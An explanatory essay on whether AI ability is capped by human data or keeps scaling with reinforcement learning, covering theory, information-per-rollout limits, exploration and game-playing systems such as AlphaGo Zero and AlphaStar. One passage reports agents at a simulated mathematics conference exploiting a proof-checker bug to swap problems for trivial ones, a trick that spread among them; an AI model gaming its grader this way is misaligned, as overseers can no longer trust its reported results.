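# Signs that AI progress is limited by human data or scales with experience

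## What the two trajectories are and what each predicts

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two ways. They learn from what people have written, such as books, web pages, computer code and solutions that experts write for the models, and they learn from their own attempts at tasks, keeping what works. Early models learned almost entirely in the first way, and developers have since relied increasingly on the second.

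How far AI will go depends a good deal on whether its progress is limited by human data or scales with experience. If human examples and judgement set the limit, ability should level off near the best that people can do. If systems can improve further through trial and error, ability should keep rising as they gather experience, with no particular reason to stop at the human level. Forecasters would like to know which is happening before the outcome is obvious.

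### How a language model learns mathematics

Suppose a model is learning to solve maths problems, and one easy problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer is 5,050.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Many pages in that text discuss the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Some explain the trick, credited by legend to the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, of pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on to make fifty pairs that each add up to 101. The model learns the trick because it helps to predict such pages.

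The result is a base model, meaning a language model that has been through pre-training but no later stage. It continues text, so given the sum, it may solve it, or it may write question 2 of an imaginary exam paper, since exam papers often continue that way. Developers therefore usually train it to imitate experts' worked solutions. They may also ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to favor the kind people prefer.

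In reinforcement learning (RL), the system instead makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model might write sixteen complete solutions to the sum, each called a rollout. A short program checks the last line of each rollout and gives 1 point for 5,050 and 0 for anything else. A score from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. For software, the check might be a unit test, which runs the code and compares its output with the correct output. For a formal proof, it is a proof checker, a program that inspects every logical step.

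If four of the sixteen solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right solutions score 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. In one common family of methods, the update raises or lowers the probability of each solution's text in proportion to that difference. This repeats for many thousands of problems. The grader checks only whether the final answer is 5,050, so a method that no human has ever used gets full marks if it reaches that number, as does a bad argument that happens to reach it. If all sixteen solutions fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the quality of the base model matters even at this stage.

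An RL environment consists of a problem, the setting in which the model attempts it, and a grader. The setting can be a blank page or a computer with files and a web browser. In self-play, the system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. For example, one copy might invent sums for another to solve.

After training, the developer can still use more computation when running the model, which is called test-time compute. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or try the sum sixty-four times and return the most frequent result. Researchers also use repeated tries to measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that finds 5,050 only once in sixteen tries still gets credit for the sum at pass@16.

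### The argument for an era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a short position paper, makes the best-known case against relying on human data. David Silver worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, most of the text that could still improve a strong model is already in use or soon will be. Some of what people would want from such a model, such as a new theorem or technology, is not in the text because nobody has thought of it yet. Having a model write extra training text by a fixed recipe helps only until the model has learned what the recipe can teach. They want a source of data that gets better as the learner does. A learner's own interaction with the world has that property. In a game,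 for example, a stronger player gets into more instructive positions.

When developers train a model on human preferences, an expert judges the model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they argue that it usually caps the model's performance, because the model cannot discover better strategies that the rater doesn't appreciate. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which are signals that come from the environment. An expert who judges a cake by its recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was good is supplying a grounded reward. Developers could score a health assistant on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor on exam results, and a system that designs materials on measured tensile strength.

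They argue that a machine that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making predictions and seeing them fail. On this view, a system that never tested its predictions against the world would keep repeating the assumptions of its sources.

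Silver and Sutton still see a role for human data. "Experience and human data are not exact opposites," they concede in a footnote, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are a large part of that experience. They also expect users to say what they want and how satisfied they are, so that a small amount of human data guides a large amount of autonomous learning. AlphaProof, a mathematics system they cite as an early success, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own. A model that learns from human text first and then improves by practice is therefore consistent with their thesis and should not count as evidence against it.

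The paper reports no new experiment, and some steps in its argument are stronger than others. Hardly anyone disputes that the supply of good text is finite. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, but they are less sure that this matters. Naive training on a model's own output can make the next model worse, but a developer can also use test-time compute to improve the output before training on it. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". The disagreement is partly about terms, since solutions that a model wrote and a proof checker approved can be called either synthetic data or experience.

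Human judgement does limit how capable a model trained on it can become, but the limit is probably higher than it sounds, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A referee can follow a proof he could never have discovered, and a model trained on his verdicts can in principle become better than he is at finding proofs.

The last step, from games to real life, is the weakest. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but failed to extend to open-ended ones. They think RL can now make that move because language models can act in the world, and the world is full of numbers such as costs, yields, exam results and error rates. But not all of these numbers make good rewards. One quarter's profit is a poor guide to whether a strategy was wise, and a grade that takes five years to arrive doesn't allow many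 rollouts.

Sutton (2019) made a related point about the whole field in *The Bitter Lesson*. He found that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, kept beating methods that relied on built-in human knowledge. In speech recognition, for example, statistical models displaced programs full of expert knowledge about phonemes and the vocal tract. Language models don't fit this history neatly, because their learning method is very general but nearly everything they learn from in pre-training is human knowledge.

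### Three trajectories

The human-data-capped trajectory is the hypothesis that AI ability levels off near what human examples and human judgement contain, however much compute developers add. Under this hypothesis, AI could still be far faster and cheaper than people, and reinforcement learning could still be worth paying for, provided it only makes models reliable at things they could already do sometimes.

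On the experience-scaling trajectory, ability keeps rising past the best humans in many fields as systems learn from more of their own attempts. Because the prediction covers many fields, a program that plays superhuman Go and can do nothing else does not confirm the hypothesis.

The checkable-only trajectory lies between these two. On this trajectory, experience takes systems past humans only where a program can score attempts automatically and reliably. That includes mathematics with a proof checker and much of programming, but not tasks like writing a good history of the French Revolution. This hypothesis differs from experience-scaling mostly on whether a model that has practised on a million checkable problems also gets better at uncheckable ones, or only at checkable ones.

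The word "reliably" matters in that definition because strong optimisation exposes the flaws in a grader. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Their report treats the design of scores that keep working above the human level as an unsolved problem. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper, likewise shifts attention from the learning algorithm to the environments in which a system trains and works. If the difficulty lies in those environments and their graders, engineers can make more tasks checkable, field by field, and the checkable-only trajectory could slowly turn into the experience-scaling one.

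"Capped" could also mean at least three things. The lowest cap is the average human, which is roughly the level Genewein and colleagues use when they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Current systems already exceed that level in many respects. The next cap is the best human in each field, and systems have passed that in mathematics too. The same report lists a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups.

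The highest cap is the pooled knowledge of all humans, and it is much harder to rule out. No mathematician has read everything. A system that has could combine a lemma from one field with a technique from another and prove a new theorem without going beyond ideas that people had already written down. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind, the "abstraction barrier", which they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. It holds that systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, and may owe their superhuman results to speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a modern model would reason its way to general relativity if its training text were just as vast but stopped before Newton. Nobody has run that experiment at scale, so this remains an intuition, which Silver and Sutton share about systems that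 learn only by imitation.

The pooled version can become too easy to defend for the same reason. Almost any discovery looks like recombination once somebody has explained it. In the comparisons below, "capped" means capped at the level of the best human experts unless otherwise noted.

### What each trajectory predicts

A long-run hypothesis is useful to a forecaster only if it also implies something about the nearer term. The predictions below are tendencies, and someone determined to defend the hypothesis in any column could explain away one or two misses.

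| Kind of evidence | Human-data-capped | Checkable-only | Experience-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Imitation cannot much exceed its sources, and practice inherits the limits of the base model | Practice exceeds human sources as far as the score is accurate | Practice has no human-level limit, and imperfect scores are good enough |
| Record of games and other narrow systems | Superhuman results stay within a few closed problems | Superhuman results appear wherever an exact score or simulator exists | The same methods spread from games to open-ended work |
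| Training without human examples | Systems end up weaker than those that learn from people | Systems match or beat human-taught ones on scored tasks | Systems match or beat human-taught ones, and the skill carries over to other tasks |
| Whether RL adds abilities | Given enough attempts, the base model solves whatever the RL-trained model solves | RL adds new abilities in the fields where it has a checker | RL adds new abilities, including in fields outside its training |
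| Returns to more RL compute | Gains flatten near expert level | Gains continue on scored tasks and flatten elsewhere | Gains continue on both |
| Returns to more test-time compute | Extra thinking soon stops helping | Extra thinking helps where a check can pick out the right attempt | Extra thinking helps on open-ended work too |
| Share of training compute that goes to RL | Rises, then stalls as returns fade | Rises, mostly for mathematics and code | Rises until it dominates, over a widening range of environments |
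| Open problems that had defeated experts | Few solutions, close to known methods | Many in mathematics and computing, few elsewhere | Many, in the laboratory sciences as well |
| Work that no program can check | Quality levels off at or below that of the best experts | Quality levels off at or below that of the best experts | Quality passes the best experts, perhaps after a delay |
| Spending on human experts | Keeps growing, since expert knowledge is the scarce input | Moves from worked answers to tasks and graders, and stays high in uncheckable fields | Falls relative to spending on compute |

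Some rows distinguish between the trajectories much better than others. Solutions to famous open problems in mathematics count heavily against a cap at the best human, but they do little to decide between the checkable-only and experience-scaling trajectories, which both predict them. Results on work that no program can check are more useful for deciding between those two, but they are also the hardest to measure because they can't be scored automatically.

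A signpost is an observation that is more probable under one trajectory than under the other. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one trajectory divided by its probability under the other. Suppose judges in blind comparisons come to prefer an AI system's legal strategies to those of leading barristers. If a forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now under experience-scaling and a 20% chance under the human-data-capped trajectory, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the forecaster's odds in favour of experience-scaling should triple.

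When an observation is about equally probable either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should hardly move, even if the news is striking. Funding is an example. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. These ventures show that the two men believe what they wrote and that investors find them persuasive. But investors can be persuaded of things that are false, so the sum would not be very surprising even if human data turned out to be the limit.

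Which trajectory holds affects when AI passes human ability, and perhaps matters more for the years afterward. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains in hardware (about 1.5 times), spending on it (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times), and conclude that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. On the experience-scaling trajectory, that growth produces better systems, so AI would pass the best humans in field after field and keep improving, held back mainly where experience is slow to collect. Silver and Sutton point out, for example, that a new drug still needs trials, which take time. On the human-data-capped trajectory, the same growth produces more copies of a system at about expert level, and there might never be a single system that is broadly better than the best experts. Progress would be slower but would continue, since millions of tireless experts working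 together may achieve what no individual could. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI collectives would stall near human intelligence. On the checkable-only trajectory, AI would pass human ability at different times in different fields. Mathematics and software would run years ahead of law or management, and the pace of everything else would depend heavily on whether AI research itself, where some results can be scored automatically and others rest on judgement, counts as checkable.

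## Theory: why imitation might cap ability and why trial and error might not

One reason imitation might cap ability is that pre-training rewards a model for matching human text, including its mistakes. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose all the text comes from one teacher who repeatedly adds up the numbers from 1 to 100, writing the correct answer, 5,050, 80% of the time and 5,500 the rest. A model that gives 5,050 a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that gives it 99% is better at arithmetic, but its average loss is 1.34 bits because each of the teacher's mistakes adds a large penalty. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80%, and a perfect imitator makes the mistake as often as the teacher does.

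Imitating many experts does not by itself make a learner better than the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts who answer the same questions, with each training example coming from one of them at random. A learner with unlimited data ends up reproducing the average of their behaviour. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

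### Dropping the experts' mistakes

That proof assumes that the model draws its answers from its learned probabilities unchanged. A developer can instead make likely answers likelier by lowering a setting called the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the teacher's 80% becomes 94%, and near zero the model writes 5,050 every time. The model then outscores the teacher without having any information that the teacher lacked.

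When a model is trained to imitate many experts, sampling from it at low temperature works like taking a majority vote among them. This can produce better decisions than any one expert makes if the experts make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the model will consistently repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. From about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess, they kept only those by players up to a chosen rating, and trained small models to predict the next character in the written record of moves. The models were not given a board or a list of rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. Models trained only on players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at roughly 1,500 when the temperature was 0.001. With a gap of roughly 500 points, the model trained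 on the weakest players would be expected to score about nine points in ten against the best players in its training data. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the model was avoiding blunders at critical moments.

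A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who does. Consistent with this, they found that the stronger players' moves in common positions varied less, which leaves less for a vote to correct. This failure matters as much to a forecaster as the two successes, because voting helps where people mostly know what to do and sometimes slip, whereas on an open research problem none of the experts has the answer. The researchers say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

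### Combining what different people know

A model can also gain by pooling knowledge. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of facts about fictional entities, so that no model could have learned them before, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and wrote about them. In one version, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, which is again the effect of voting. In another version, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, concentrated in one field. The model was nearly perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own fields.

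No expert could answer the hardest questions, because each needed two facts known by different experts, as if one person knew who founded a company and another knew where the founder was born. The model got 34% right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules, and over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step.

So a model trained only to imitate can know more than any one person and can combine facts that nobody had combined. This is a small laboratory version of the highest cap described earlier, the pooled knowledge of all humans, and it gives no reason to expect imitation to exceed that cap. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", meaning abilities that were not in the experts' data in any form.

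### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that predicting text can take more ability than writing it, because some text records things its author did not work out. A tutorial on encryption might print a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. To predict the factors from the product, a model would have to factorise it, which may be beyond any existing computer. The results section of a chemistry paper is a less extreme case. The chemists only had to read their instruments, while a model predicting the readings would need to understand the reaction. The loss therefore keeps falling past the human level as a model gets better at such predictions.

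As several readers replied to Yudkowsky, however, training doesn't necessarily produce the abilities it rewards. One objected that nobody had given a reason to think real architectures, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever predict that well. The encryption example tends to support this objection, because no amount of reading is likely to teach a model to factorise such numbers. The same reader pointed out that even a superhuman predictor would still use its ability to predict human text. If asked to continue the teacher's sums, it would predict the teacher's mistakes and reproduce them. Some further step is needed to direct the ability towards giving correct answers, and reinforcement learning is one candidate.

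A more general objection rests on a theorem from information theory that processing data cannot add information to it. On this view, a learner could never extract more from its data than the source put in, and a system that practises against itself could learn nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the theorem is correct but assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules turn squares on a grid on or off. The rules don't refer to objects, but running them produces "gliders" and other shapes that move and collide in regular ways. An unlimited observer would just run the rules, but a limited one has to learn about gliders, and so learns structure that appears nowhere in the program that made the data. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a limited observer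 can extract in this way.

Their other puzzle for the classical theory is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with no human games. The rules of each game and the training method fit into a short description, yet the trained network contains a great deal of useful knowledge. That knowledge was implicit in the rules, and computation made it usable. AlphaZero shows that practice can in principle teach something new, but not how much computation a given subject would need.

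### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Reinforcement learning has its own theoretical difficulty, which is that the model gets very little information for the computation it uses. If a model passes a task with probability p, the score from one rollout carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The formula measures surprise. A score that everyone could have predicted teaches almost nothing, and the maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. The last column below gives the chance that sixteen rollouts include at least one pass and one fail, without which the common training methods have nothing to compare.

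| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts needed per bit | Chance that 16 rollouts are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | about 2 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 88 | 1.6% |

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information models get from pre-training and from reinforcement learning (RL). In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a model that has already learned a good deal can predict most tokens fairly well, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In RL, a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per attempt. Reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token.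 For software tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens. Overall, Ord estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

John Schulman and colleagues reached a similar estimate in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) and tested a consequence of it. If RL supplies so few bits, a model should need little room to store them. They froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only a small add-on of about 3 million parameters, which worked as well as training the whole model. Their run used around 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, the RL behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

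Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached 83%.

These results can support either side. Thirteen numbers cannot store a method for solving word problems, so the model must have had one already, and practice only made it use the method reliably, as a cap on ability would predict. This is a favourable case, though, because the problems are easy and, as Morris and colleagues note, this family of models may have seen similar ones in pre-training. But the experiment also shows that learning from few bits can produce large gains. A model learning from a worked solution can't tell which features led to the right answer, so it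 has to absorb all of them, down to the choice of words. When its own attempts are scored instead, the features that go with success accumulate over many attempts and the rest cancel out.

The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds this into a general reply to Ord. It argues that pre-training provides many bits about the wording of the internet, most of them irrelevant to whether a program runs, while RL provides far fewer bits, all about success. If the density of information were what mattered, a model should improve faster by imitating its own successful rollouts token by token, but according to the essay this works less well than RL. The essay describes itself as speculative. It concedes to Ord that a few relevant bits, though enough to move a model a short way from its pre-trained state, could not teach it a language from scratch.

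Ord accepts that some bits are worth more than others and that a ceiling on information doesn't measure what a model learns. He guesses that the shortage will appear as a lack of breadth. RL would then make a model far better than humans at the tasks it practises but do little for the thousands of subjects it doesn't practise. DeepMind's Go program, for example, became superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Ord's guess is close to the checkable-only trajectory, and the later evidence on uncheckable work can test it.

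Developers can also get more information from each rollout. They can give marks for partial success, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a finely graded score. They can start from a better base model, which can raise the success rate on some tasks from 0.1% to 10% and so make each rollout about forty times as informative. Or they can adjust the tasks. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered training towards a 50% success rate by starting some attempts partway through an earlier one. When the model usually failed a task, it continued from the opening of a successful attempt, and when it usually passed, it had to recover from the opening of a failed one. On software tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time. Self-play has a similar effect without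 these adjustments, because a model beats a copy of itself about half the time.

### The exploration problem

All of these replies need the model to succeed occasionally, so it matters how rare success can be. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model reads a string of bits and must say whether the number of ones is odd or even. It is extremely hard to train a neural network to answer immediately, but easy to train it to work through the string step by step. Most examples in the training text gave only the answer, and a minority showed the steps.

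When a quarter of the examples showed the steps, the model still guessed at random on 50-bit strings after pre-training on about ten million examples, because its most likely response was the short one. A brief period of RL then raised its accuracy to 100%, since the long responses were right more often and training favoured them. In a simplified model, the number of RL rounds needed provably grows only with the logarithm of how rare the worked examples are, as long as they are not exponentially rare in the length of the string.

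Correct answers can easily become exponentially rare as the number of decisions they require grows. If a proof takes twenty decisions and the model gets each right half the time, about one attempt in a million succeeds. With forty decisions, it is about one in a trillion. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) formalizes this problem for a learner that can access the base model only by sampling from it. If the base model assigns very little probability to good answers, every algorithm in that setting must run for a long time, even one that needs few scored attempts.

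When no attempt succeeds, the model stops learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a run on a task beyond the base model's reach, in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a route through a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long. They tried plain RL and three methods meant for sparse rewards, which give credit for intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. All four scored zero throughout. *POPE* (2026) reports that giving a larger model a bonus for trying unusual tokens left about as many hard problems unsolved as before.

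Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded when they mixed in easier networks, with five branches of five points, and left the algorithm unchanged. The choice of easier task mattered a lot. The model learned to check two branches and give up when the easier networks had only two, and it learned to look up the answer without searching when their branches were very short.

Partial credit can also help a model learn tasks that it can't solve at first. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), trainers gave a model programming tasks that it had never fully solved. They first rewarded it for each unit test its code passed, which raised its success rate just above zero. They then rewarded it only when its code passed every test. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed to nearly 100%.

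These are small models on narrow tasks, but they show that practice can go past its starting point only if it has a series of tasks or partial scores in which each step is within reach of the last. Self-play supplies this series automatically in games. In mathematics, someone has to find easier problems that teach the right habits, and nobody knows in advance which problems those are for a question that no human has answered. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes the exploration problem as still far from solved, and says that developers mostly get round it by adding human examples of the behaviour they want before RL begins. If they always have to do that, human data is still the limit, though indirectly.

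### What theory rules out and what it leaves open

The chess models are a counterexample to the simplest argument for a cap, that a model trained on human text cannot surpass the people who wrote it. The scarcity of bits does not limit ability either, though it may well limit breadth. For ability to scale with experience, growth in compute is not enough. It also takes a supply of suitable tasks, because more attempts at a task where success is exponentially rare will achieve nothing at any realistic scale.

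These theoretical results should not change the odds much between the three trajectories, because a theorem is true whichever one holds, so its likelihood ratio is 1. They do change how to interpret other evidence. Voting and pooling predict that a model could beat every specialist on an exam with known answers, so that result is consistent with the view that pooled human knowledge caps ability. A solution that no expert had, reached through practice, would be harder to reconcile with that view.

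Researchers have to measure how often today's base models happen to find such solutions, how far a series of easier tasks can extend beyond what people already know how to do, and whether skill gained on scored tasks carries over to unscored ones. The answers depend on the particular model and tasks, so they cannot be derived from theory.

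## The historical record of game-playing and other narrow systems

The longest record of machines learning from their own attempts comes from games. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that match or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games and the video game Dota 2. Silver and Sutton also cite a few successes outside games, such as managing the cooling of data centres. A forecaster can use these programs as a reference class, a set of similar past cases that gives a starting estimate. How far that estimate applies to general-purpose AI depends on why the programs succeeded, which is easier to understand by also looking at games in which practice alone did badly.

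### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. No computer can search every possible sequence of moves, so a program must estimate well which moves are worth examining and which player is winning.

AlphaGo first got that judgement from people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that DeepMind trained one neural network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it by reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained a second network to predict the winner from any position, using games the first network had played against itself. During a match, Monte Carlo tree search tried out sequences of moves that the first network rated as likely, and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui,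 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) used no human games. Its single network started with random settings, so its first moves were random. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, taking about 0.4 seconds. This search usually found a much better move than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determined who had won. Training then adjusted the network to favour the search's choices more strongly and to predict the game's result more accurately from each position. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

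In its first run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

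AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

The speed surprised people who followed the subject. The forum post *alpha go zero comments* describes its writer's earlier guess that if learning from human games took about a month, learning the same things from scratch would take from three months to years.

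### The same network taught by people and by itself

DeepMind also ran the cleanest comparison in this record. It trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then compared the two copies.

| Measure | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |
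| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The self-taught network was worse at predicting a professional's moves and much better at winning. (On the middle row, the paper's main text ranks the two the other way round, but the errors it lists are lower for self-play.) The two skills overlap a good deal, since the move the self-taught network rated highest was also the professional's about half the time. But beyond some point, imitating people more closely and playing better were different goals. Progress in pre-training a language model is measured by how well it predicts what people do.

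The comparison has two limitations. The human games came from amateurs, so it doesn't show how strong a network could become by imitating only professionals. It also compares pure imitation with pure practice, whereas developers of language models use imitation first and then practice. AlphaGo Master is closer to that approach, because it began with human games and then improved by the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. Master lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but it is unclear whether the human start held it back, because Master also relied on hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero did without. For the question of whether human data caps performance, it matters more that Master started from human data and still became far stronger than any human.

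DeepMind then applied almost the same method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and overtook the champion program Stockfish after four. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the final evaluation the system won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero also beat the champion program at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

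The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that "it is possible to be general *and* strong". Its training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that mastered chess learned nothing about Go. DeepMind acknowledged in its 2018 announcement that AI systems with one highly developed skill often failed when the task changed even slightly.

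Self-play was an old idea by then, and for a long time its results in Go were poor. NeuroGo (1996) and the later RLGO both learned from games against themselves and reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero also learned by self-play but became far stronger, with much deeper networks, a search inside the training loop and vastly more computation. The failure of early attempts is therefore weak evidence that a method is capped, including early attempts to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work.

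### StarCraft and the need for human examples

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. They have about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a "league" of its own past and present versions, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

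To measure how much the human games mattered, the researchers removed them in stages. They simplified the setting to one map and one pairing of armies, and measured strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about three games in four. A program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent scores 418.

| How the program learned | Elo rating |
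|---|---|
| Practice only, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then practice | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with added rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Practice without human data produced a program weaker than the "very easy" opponent. The cause was again the exploration problem, which Vinyals and colleagues illustrate with an example. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so training makes it less likely to build them. To discover that aircraft can be worth building, it would have to stumble on a long sequence of correct decisions.

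Starting from human play was not enough either. Practice after imitation added only 84 points. When the researchers also kept the program close to the variety of strategies that people use, it gained another 520. Human data was useful here mainly as a guide to which strategies were worth trying. Practice alone was very inefficient over the experiment's ten billion steps, though it might have worked eventually if the experiment had continued.

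AlphaStar fits the experience-scaling trajectory less well than AlphaGo Zero does. It became far better than the average player it had imitated, but it ranked in the top 0.2%, which does not clearly put it above the best human. DeepMind (2019) expected the same techniques to work in many other domains, and developers now train language models with imitation followed by practice.

### Diplomacy and the need to understand people

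Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Winning almost always requires cooperating with some of the other players. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

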